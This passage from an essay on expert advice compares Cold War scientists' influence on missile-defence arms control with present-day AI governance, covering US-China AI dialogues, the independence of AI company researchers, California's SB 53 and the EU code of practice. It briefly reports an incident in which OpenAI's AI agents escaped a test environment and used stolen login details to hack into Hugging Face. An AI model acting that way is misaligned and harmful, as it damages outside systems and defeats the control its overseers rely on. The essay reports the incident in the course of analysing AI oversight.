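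American officials were making the same proposal through diplomatic channels. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about a lunch with William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, on 16 January 1964. Foster told him that both countries could give up major missile defence systems, and estimated that one would cost $15 billion to $20 billion. So the Soviet government would have heard the idea in 1964 even if no scientist had gone to India.

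Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, recalls in *On Libya Antimissile defense* (2023) that Kirill Novikov, his superior at the Foreign Ministry, had him collect every American message on the subject, whether it came through ambassadors or through scholars who attended Pugwash. By late 1965 or early 1966 he had enough to take to Gromyko, who crossed out a three-month deadline and then signed a note asking the party leadership to order a full study.

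The note caused an uproar. Shchukin, one of the main advocates of the Soviet system, called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, in March 1966 Dobrynin sounded out Foster about a deal that would limit both defences and offensive missiles. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

In June 1967 President Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey. McNamara argued that missile defences would drive both countries to build more missiles, but Kosygin refused to limit defences. Three and a half years after the conference in India, the scientists had apparently persuaded Millionshchikov but not his government.

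Yet when Doty's group met in Moscow that December, the Soviet participants themselves put reducing missile defences on the agenda, with the aim of "keeping them thin". *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of the meeting, includes the Americans' arguments. Doty set out the theory of stability and said that each side often overreacted to what the other was building. Ruina agreed, and compared the arms race to a ratchet that could move forwards but not backwards. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, added that the United States was developing missiles with several warheads in response to Soviet interceptors.

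Wiesner explained why limits on defences and limits on offensive missiles depended on each other. He had once suggested that each country keep only 100 to 200 missiles. With so few, even a modest defence would be extremely unsettling, because it might stop most of a retaliatory strike. But if both countries gave up all their missiles, a defence could be useful against a few that someone had hidden.

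The Soviet participants also brought their own arguments and questions. The historian Vladimir Khvostov was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offence and defence together, which he called very different from what they had said in India. Wiesner agreed that the Soviet side had been asking for this for some time. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa and his colleagues asked why Americans praised their own hidden submarines but worried about Soviet mobile land-based missiles. Rathjens replied that submarines were large enough to count during production, whereas the mobile missiles were harder to see. Kapitsa also called the Vietnam War a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an arms agreement while it continued.

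On 1 July 1968 the two governments announced that they would negotiate on offensive and defensive weapons together. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until late 1969. Shchukin, who had asked how anyone could forbid defence, joined the Soviet delegation that negotiated the treaty banning most missile defences.

### How good is the evidence?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that the scientists mattered. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) found the argument powerful and noted that Evangelista compares the scientists' influence with other explanations. In Evangelista's account, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had the standing to take an unwelcome argument to the leadership. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* likewise credits the two men with helping to persuade their government.

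Evangelista interviewed participants such as Doty, Ruina and Rotblat and used Soviet archives. But the party files cited in his 1995 article concern Pugwash meetings on nuclear testing between 1957 and 1960. They show who approved a delegation but do not record what Artsimovich told Brezhnev about interceptors ten years later. According to conversation notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), he had found less in the archives than one might hope. Rani, who relies heavily on Evangelista's book, found very little evidence of scientists appealing directly to Soviet leaders.

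Millionshchikov left the most striking piece of written evidence. In a draft report to the Soviet Academy's governing body, dated 24 September 1972, he credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists them:

- the Limited Test Ban Treaty
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor
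- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the ABM Treaty
- the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles

Millionshchikov chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee and was writing to the institution that oversaw it, so he had a strong reason to credit Pugwash. His list also includes agreements that had other obvious causes. The report is therefore better evidence of what he thought the meetings were for than of what they achieved. He valued them because people who knew the problems could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible. The report also shows that by 1972 a senior Soviet scientist could safely tell his superiors that an idea from a meeting with foreigners had become policy.

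Pugwash made similar claims for itself. Its newsletter, Pugwash (1964), said there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each side keep a small deterrent while disarming. Its evidence was that the ideas discussed at Pugwash closely matched those at the official talks in Geneva. But Soviet delegates knew their government's thinking, so the match could equally mean that they had brought the idea to Pugwash.

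Participants can misremember dates. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, his 1997 account, Gell-Mann puts the Glassboro meeting in 1965, two years too early. This makes the idea seem to have travelled from the scientists to the summit much faster than it did. He is more believable about Millionshchikov's change of mind, partly because other Americans noticed it too.

A letter from 1983 is harder to dismiss because it came from the Soviet side, which had been persuaded. After President Reagan proposed a new missile defence, a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Von Hippel (2013) describes the letter in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*. The Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and counterproductive, and they asked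 whether the Americans had changed their minds. They wanted American allies against Reagan's plan, so they had a reason to flatter the Americans, but they are unlikely to have invented a story in which their own teachers had been wrong.

### The case that Moscow had its own reasons

This evidence makes it very likely that Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds. It is less certain that those scientists changed Soviet policy, because the leadership had several other reasons to agree.

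The Moscow system was "hopelessly inadequate" because its designers had prepared it for only six or seven incoming missiles, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). Timerbaev says that Novikov already knew an effective defence of the whole country was virtually impossible and that trying to build one would waste billions of roubles. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington.

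The American programme gave the Soviet Union another reason to accept a limit on missile defences. At the time of the Glassboro meeting, only the Soviet Union was building one, so a limit would have stopped only Soviet work. Three months later McNamara announced Sentinel, an American missile defence system, and a limit would now also restrain a rival with better electronics. This explains the timing of the Soviet change at least as well as the scientists' arguments do.

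Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. In one, Soviet technical advisers had all given up on missile defence, and the leaders would have accepted limits without hearing any theory of stability. In the other, some of the leaders' advisers were still optimistic, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. So the chance that the scientists made the difference is about one in two. It may be lower, since Rani also points out that Soviet leaders would have heard the same warnings from American officials. A commenter on the study reasonably asked how such an uncertain effect could count as a "big win" for unofficial dialogue.

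Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish direct influence on policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably influenced that climate and may also have influenced policy directly. For missile defence, Timerbaev's file supports something in between, since conversations with scholars were only some of the messages that persuaded Gromyko to order a study. By December 1967 the Soviet side also had people who could discuss the American argument in detail, which probably made the later negotiations easier even if it did not cause them.

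### Chinese and American talks on AI

Several dialogues now bring Chinese and Western experts together on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest in form to Pugwash. Senior computer scientists lead them, participants attend by invitation, and each meeting ends with a public statement.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao | Public statements from meetings in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai |
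| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, from 2019 | Scholars, former officials and retired officers from both countries | Papers on military AI and a shared glossary |
| Private talks in Geneva, 2023 | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere, with Chinese experts | No public agreement |
| Official talks in Geneva, May 2024 | American and Chinese officials | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |

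At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five "red lines". AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. In Venice that September, participants asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that governments could verify.

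These statements show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on what to worry about. There is much less evidence that they changed either government's policy. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. But Chinese officials and scientists had been discussing AI risks among themselves for years, so the meeting may not have prompted the call. Pugwash's claim about the proposal of 1962 rests on the same kind of evidence.

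The official origins of the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear use, in November 2024, are easier to trace. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control over nuclear use in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The red lines agreed in Beijing did not cover decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Brookings-Tsinghua group is a more plausible influence, since its members had spent years discussing military AI. But the American proposal did not depend on the group, much as Foster's did not depend on Pugwash in 1964. If the unofficial talks mattered, it was probably because they made Chinese officials familiar with the idea before an American president raised it.

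The official talks have also run into the problem Kapitsa raised about Vietnam. At Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. No second round took place before Biden left office. An unofficial group can keep meeting during such a dispute, as Doty's did, but it cannot remove the cause of the dispute.

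Some Chinese participants have standing like Millionshchikov's. Fu Ying, who has led the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, is a former vice foreign minister. Xi Jinping personally wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. But a letter of praise does not necessarily give Yao a chance to argue about policy, and he does not run a weapons programme, whereas Shchukin helped to oversee the Soviet arms industry while he was debating with Wiesner.

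Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience carries over easily to China. Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, and their contact with Americans was so rare that what they learned from it was especially valuable. Chinese and American researchers meet far more often. He also asks whether China's leaders could act on scientists' advice if the security establishment opposed it. According to his 1995 article, Soviet campaigners for disarmament could speak much more freely after 1989 but became less effective, because a weaker central government could no longer carry out the policies they persuaded it to adopt. China's government is still highly centralised, so a few well-placed scientists could have a large effect if its leaders listened to them.

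The gap between the AI talks and the earlier nuclear talks may be larger on the American side. Doty's group included a former presidential science adviser and a future national security adviser, and it met officials before it left. The best-known Western scientists at the AI safety dialogues include Bengio and Hinton, who work in Canada and have no comparable place in the American government. The Brookings group has former American officials but does not build frontier models. The companies that met Chinese experts in 2023 do, and they can change how they train a model without waiting for a treaty. But they also compete with Chinese developers, so their Chinese counterparts have the same reason the National Security Council had in 1967 to suspect the other side of trying to gather intelligence.

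## The independence of expert advisers

Most of the Americans who argued against missile defence in Moscow in December 1967 could get a hearing in Washington because they had worked there. Admirers of the arms controllers tend to call them independent and critics deny it, but the two camps often mean different things by the word. An adviser can be:

- free of an employer's interest, so that no honest answer would cost the people who pay the adviser
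- free to publish, so that outsiders can check the advice
- free to dissent without losing a job, a security clearance or access to officials
- free of the assumptions of the people who want the advice, and so able to question what they take for granted

Few advisers have had all four freedoms. A tenured professor with a clearance can oppose the president and keep a university salary, but cannot publish classified evidence. A campaigner without a clearance is under no such restriction, but may not know the facts.

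Assumptions may be the hardest to escape, because nobody has to enforce them. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) quotes the memoir of Victor Weisskopf, a Los Alamos physicist who secretly hoped the bomb would prove impossible. His misgivings faded as the daily work absorbed him. He wrote that when Germany surrendered, the thought of quitting "did not even cross my mind".

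### Who paid the arms controllers

The historian Benjamin Wilson argues in *Strange Stability* (2025) that the arms controllers served the military institutions they claimed to restrain. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he describes them as "very much attached" to those institutions, including successful weapons contractors. He calls them "R&D elites", meaning prestigious scientists who advised the government while representing organisations that depended on military research and development.

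Many academic physicists more than doubled their salaries by consulting for the Pentagon in the summer, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). Defence contractors arranged the work, and the physicists resented how much the contractors made from it. In 1960 the Defense Department began to fund JASON, a group of academic scientists who studied military problems, many of which were secret.

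Some of the rewards were scientific. In the early 1960s, consultants including Nicolaas Bloembergen and Charles Townes studied whether lasers could destroy missiles. According to AIP's *Light and Shadow* (2018), this work launched nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light interacts with matter, and Bloembergen later won a Nobel Prize for his work in that field. A physicist who had that experience had a reason besides the fees to value military research.

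Wilson thinks these interests explain why the advisers kept returning to a position he calls "development without deployment". A scientist could tell Congress that a missile defence was not worth building and also advise the Pentagon to pay for research on a better one. The laboratories lost little if the defence was not built, and the research funding kept them in business.

Disarmament would have ended the research as well. Wilson says the arms controllers put enormous effort into arguing that disarmament was utopian because nobody could verify it or erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb, and because the first country to rearm would gain a great advantage. He remarks that this conclusion suited their employers. Publishers Weekly's admiring review, *Strange Stability* (2025), adds that the scientists' technical criticism of weapons drew antiwar debates away from disarmament. For example,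 a witness who wants to abolish missiles has little to contribute to a Senate hearing on whether a radar can recognise a decoy.

The argument about rearmament could still be correct, however convenient it was. Hedley Bull was just as sceptical of disarmament at the London School of Economics, where he had no weapons laboratory to protect. Wilson also goes too far when he says the advisers "always" argued for more weapons research. Bethe and Wiesner wanted a complete test ban, which would have restricted weapons development, and Teller, who then directed a weapons laboratory, fought it for that reason. The ABM Treaty fits Wilson's account better, since it limited deployment and left much of the research legal, but it was the Pentagon that had insisted on the right to keep testing.

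The charge is older than Wilson's book, which added documents to support it. In June 1968 Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote that military domination had "largely corrupted or silenced" the scientific community. The Saturday Evening Post's *50 Years Ago* reprints part of his article.

### The quarrel over Bethe and Garwin

Wilson's most disputed documents concern Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. In March 1968 the two physicists published an article in *Scientific American* on how an attacker could defeat missile defences, which became a standard text for opponents of Sentinel. In January 2026 Wilson argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both men had served the system they criticised. That April Barton Bernstein, another historian of nuclear weapons, examined Wilson's evidence item by item (Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*).

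| Evidence | Wilson's reading | Bernstein's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bethe's letter of October 1960 | Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence | The letter is ambiguous and may have endorsed a large cut |
| A report by a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, October 1965 | The panel supported further work on missile defence | Wilson quotes accurately but omits a warning that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage" |
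| Letters about the 1968 article | The physicists seem to have calculated that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders | Wilson infers the calculation without showing that they made it |
| Garwin's letter to every US senator, July 1969 | A brief mention | Garwin told the senators that he had contributed to the concepts used in Safeguard |

Bernstein also showed that Wilson had turned a committee's phrase "there may be valid arguments" into a statement that there were. Bernstein doubts that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952. If he is right, the financial argument largely fails for Garwin.

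The 1969 letter is the best evidence against the claim that Garwin hid his military work, because he used it to tell nearly everyone who was about to vote. It does not show that the work had no effect on his judgement. The matter is harder to settle for Bethe, because the government has closed his papers on national security grounds and nobody can check the six documents that Wilson copied from them. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies online.

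The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Hans Bethe* page lists three more hostile replies, by von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin and Garwin's son Tom. Other historians were more favourable. Alex Wellerstein calls the book "a cautionary tale of collaboration and self-deception" in an endorsement on Allstora's *Strange Stability* page.

Self-deception describes what the documents show better than greed does. Wilson himself says that the scientists sometimes did not realise whom they were serving. His earlier doctoral thesis, *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson, 2014), was milder still. It described arms controllers who rallied with residents against missile sites and criticised the Pentagon in Congress while also using their connections at the White House. That description fits the evidence on Garwin better than Wilson's later account does.

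### What access was worth

Defenders of the advisers reply that their access made them effective. Physics Today's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* credits summer studies by civilian scientists with reshaping American defences, sometimes against the military's wishes, when the leaders of the studies had the president's attention. The scientists' influence declined in the 1960s as the Pentagon hired its own analysts and politicians became less willing to accept technical limits on policy.

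Inside knowledge also helped when the scientists went public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) lists the opponents of missile defence in the 1969 debate, including former presidential science advisers and a former head of Pentagon research. Officials could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. Citizens also turned to the scientists. *Stopping Sentinel* describes how Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, wrote to Bethe after reading that the Army might put nuclear-armed interceptors inside the city limits.

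But an adviser who cannot publish can lend prestige to a policy he opposes. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, devotes a chapter to officials who misrepresented confidential advice on Sentinel and Safeguard. In 1969 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside scientist he had consulted about Safeguard. Panofsky told senators that he had met Packard by chance at an airport, and that he opposed the system. Few advisers could correct the record like this. When a critic challenged Murray Gell-Mann in 1972 about his work for JASON, Gell-Mann replied, "I am not free to answer," according to the activist magazine Science for the People.

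Access to officials can also lead advisers to work on the question they are given even when they doubt the policy behind it. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, opposed the Vietnam War but helped design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration, hoping it would reduce the fighting. Bridger writes that military leaders used his research to promote the outcomes he had wanted to prevent, and Kistiakowsky resigned quietly.

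JASON's members had other jobs, which partly protected the group's independence. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, describes how the group's 40-year relationship with the Defense Department briefly broke down around 2001. The Pentagon's research agency wanted to choose some of JASON's members, and JASON refused. It lost its contract, then found another sponsor in the Pentagon. Its members were able to refuse because universities paid most of their salaries.

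In 1962, the political scientist Robert Gilpin suggested a remedy for shared assumptions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he wanted scientists with opposing political views to argue against each other, and government and outside experts to work together for months on a single study. Acheson's consultants had worked in roughly that way in 1946, but without anyone who disagreed with them.

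### The price of dissent: Oppenheimer in 1954

Scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb attracted official attention early. Portside recounts that in 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission telegraphed *Scientific American* to stop an article by Bethe that questioned the decision to build the bomb. The magazine had already printed part of the run, so it destroyed those copies and ran a cut version. That summer FBI agents sought an urgent interview with Bethe after finding his name in a baby book. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* reports that he had given a silver present to the newborn child of a couple in his town, and that the father knew Julius Rosenberg, whom the FBI had arrested as a Soviet spy.

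In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against building the hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 his State Department panel tried to postpone its first test. In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission, under Lewis Strauss, suspended his security clearance in December.

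Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's friendships with Communists in the 1930s and early 1940s, which the government had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos and when it cleared him again in 1947. One concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The hearing lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers and passing summaries to Strauss. Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer loyal but would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

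A three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June, the day before his consulting contract ran out. The only scientist on each body dissented. The one on the commission was Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the bomb project.

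The commission's majority said it was judging Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his opinions. It had some evidence, since he admitted at the hearing that in 1943 he had told security officers a false story about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had overlooked that story for years, and they stopped doing so only after he had opposed a weapon they wanted. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

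The hearing did not drive other dissenters out of government. Bethe and the physicist I. I. Rabi testified for Oppenheimer and later advised Eisenhower. Bridger finds that many of the Manhattan Project scientists disliked the campaign against him but felt no deep resentment towards the government, and welcomed the new advisory posts after Sputnik. They mostly argued through official channels and trusted in persuasion. They had behaved much the same way in 1945, before the hearing, so loyalty formed in wartime may explain their caution as well as fear does.

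Nixon disbanded the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973. In *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, von Hippel writes that this was probably in large part because Garwin, who had served on it, had publicly opposed missile defence and a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. Garwin still had his job at IBM. According to Bridger, later science advisers came more often from military and industrial work, and officials frequently used them to approve decisions already made.

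### Experts employed by AI companies

Many of the people who know the most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it, and often hold shares in them. This puts them closer to the staff of a weapons laboratory than to professors who consult in the summer. The shares can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

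In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case began with an incident the company had disclosed in July, in which a large group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

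News of the dismissals came out on 1 October. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

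ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. They also worried the firings had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

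The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee can break a fair confidentiality rule with good intentions. But the rule also determines what a safety researcher may tell an outside investigator, so the dispute is partly about oversight.

The Atomic Energy Commission also said it was acting on a loss of trust in Oppenheimer, not on his opinions. But it held a hearing at which he could call witnesses, and it published a transcript of nearly a thousand pages, so historians can judge its reasons. OpenAI has given the public little more than a statement. But Oppenheimer lost access to all secret government work on nuclear weapons, whereas an AI researcher can go to a competitor.

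### Companies that hold the secrets

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods and have not named the affected algorithms.

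There is a good case for this, because a published method could help an attacker before banks and governments have changed their encryption. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. This newer encryption is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say it does not share the weaknesses.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem is, and official descriptions differ. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. These descriptions may be compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but a cryptographer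 at a university cannot check.

Bethe and Garwin knew secrets because the government had given them access. The cryptography findings, by contrast, came from company employees, who then told the government. Officials therefore depend on the companies for information about a danger that the companies' own products revealed. The companies could reduce that dependence by letting a few cryptographers whom they do not pay examine the findings in confidence and publish a judgement of their severity.

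### Reading Wilson with AI in mind

In *Strange Stability*, an essay on Wilson's book, Matias (2026), who studies technology companies from outside the industry, sees the same pattern in AI. His parallels include technologists who say only more research on dangerous systems can protect society, and scientists who keep quiet about their industry consulting. He suggests watching who gets to define "safety" and "alignment", since Wilson found that "stability" could mean whatever a strategist needed. Wilson has a similar "hunch" that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites.

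AI has a close parallel to developing missile interceptors without deploying them. A company that trains a powerful model to study its dangers, and delays releasing it, can look restrained while its research continues. This may be more dangerous with AI, because an interceptor kept in the laboratory endangered nobody, while OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers from a test environment.

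Matias is less convincing when he wonders whether "well-funded luminaries" who warn of catastrophe want something like the job security of the military-industrial complex. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and MIRI wants governments to stop the development that pays for much of the field. They may be wrong, but their warnings do not obviously benefit an employer.

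Matias applies the test to himself. He admits that researchers who call for independent evaluation are also making a financial argument, and he would like governments, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms to offer stable jobs evaluating AI independently. Who pays the auditors would still matter, since a firm that a company hires and can replace has a reason to please that company.

Outside evaluators of AI have an advantage over the critics of missile defence because they can measure many of the technology's effects directly. Matias cites a naval officer's review of Wilson's book, which argues that policymakers relied heavily on scientists' forecasts because countries so rarely use nuclear weapons. Millions of people use AI every day, so researchers can study many of its effects without a clearance or a company job. But outsiders can study unreleased models, like the ones that found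 the weaknesses in cryptography, only if the companies let them.

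## Expert groups in AI governance and what they have changed

Since 2023 governments have repeatedly asked AI experts for advice, and experts have offered a good deal more that nobody asked for. Their work takes four forms, each with its own test of success:

- A shared assessment sets out the evidence about AI. It succeeds if governments use it to decide something.
- A concept is a way of thinking about the problem, as strategic stability was for nuclear weapons. It succeeds if rival governments start to reason with it.
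- A draft rule is text that a legislature or regulator could adopt. Its success is easy to measure, because anyone can compare the draft with the final text.
- A warning asks somebody to act. It succeeds if they do so and would not have done so anyway.

| Group | Members | Who asked for the work | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California working group, 2024–25 | Three leaders and 20 co-authors, mostly at Stanford and Berkeley | The state's governor | Recommendations for a law |
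| Chairs of the EU code, 2024–25 | 13 independent experts | The European Commission | A code of practice |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2023 | More than 100 experts | Governments at the Bletchley summit | A regular assessment |
| UN scientific panel, from 2026 | 40 experts, on three-year terms | The UN General Assembly | A yearly assessment |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | More than 100 participants from 11 countries | Singapore's government, as host | A list of research priorities |
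| Rome assembly, 2026 | More than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates | Nobody in government | A warning |

### California's working group and SB 53

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. He then convened a working group to suggest a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

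The group finished in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued mainly for openness. It drew on case studies, including those of tobacco and oil companies, which knew about the harm their products did long before the public found out (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). The group endorsed no particular bill, as Wiener's office acknowledged in a California State Senate press release. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

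| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety and security practices and their testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model |
| They should disclose how they obtain training data | Nothing, though a separate state law covers some of this |
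| Outside experts should assess risks | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| The law should protect outside researchers who test models in good faith | Nothing |
| The law should protect whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, but not for contractors |
| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days, and the public can also report them |
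| Compute thresholds should be combined with other measures and kept up to date | The strictest duties apply above 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue, and a state department reviews the definitions every year |

The link between the report and the law is better documented than almost anything the nuclear experts did. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) names the working group in its opening findings, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The timing also fits. Wiener's bill originally dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and he added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents in July 2025, about three weeks after the report came out.

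But few of the ideas were new. The vetoed bill had already provided for published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster. Advocacy groups were also pressing for legislation. A California Legislature (2025) analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53.

The working group probably had its main effect on which parts of the old bill came back. The new bill kept the disclosure duties but dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom could now sign a law on frontier AI with the support of experts he had chosen himself, much as Eisenhower had the support of experts he had picked when he pursued a test ban.

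SB 53 did least on outside checking, although the experts had recommended it. An intermediate version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law therefore makes companies describe their precautions but gives outsiders little new power to check whether those descriptions are true. Newsom nevertheless called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

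### The European code of practice

In Europe, experts themselves wrote the code of practice for the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to document them and respect copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers. The Act left the details to the code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 independent experts with developing it, with comments from over 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. The 13 included Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report.

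The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The last round of comments led to changes in the safety chapter, which can be seen by comparing the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) with the final *Code of Practice* (2025).

| Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
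|---|---|
| 16 commitments on safety and security | 10 commitments |
| A separate commitment to use independent outside assessors | Outside evaluation stays, with exceptions, but in an appendix |
| A separate commitment not to punish staff who raise concerns | Part of a measure on the company's attitude to risk |
| Four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | The same four |

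The chairs merged many commitments instead of dropping them, so the shorter list is less of a retreat than it looks. The four risks are the clearest sign of expert influence. The Act's preamble mentions such dangers among many others, and the chairs turned them into a compulsory list. Companies that sign must therefore assess whether people could lose control of a model, a danger that many AI researchers thought far-fetched a few years earlier.

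The Commission and the AI Board, a body of officials from EU countries, then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The code is voluntary, but it has some legal force because a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

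The chairs had this much influence because legislators had already decided that there would be a code, so the chairs only had to fill in the details of an existing duty. Bohr and Szilard, by contrast, had to persuade heads of government that there was a problem.

### Scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the largest attempt to establish what experts agree on. Governments asked for it at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio has led it since. The first full edition was published in January 2025, two short updates that autumn, and the second edition on 3 February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts writing the report had full discretion over its content.

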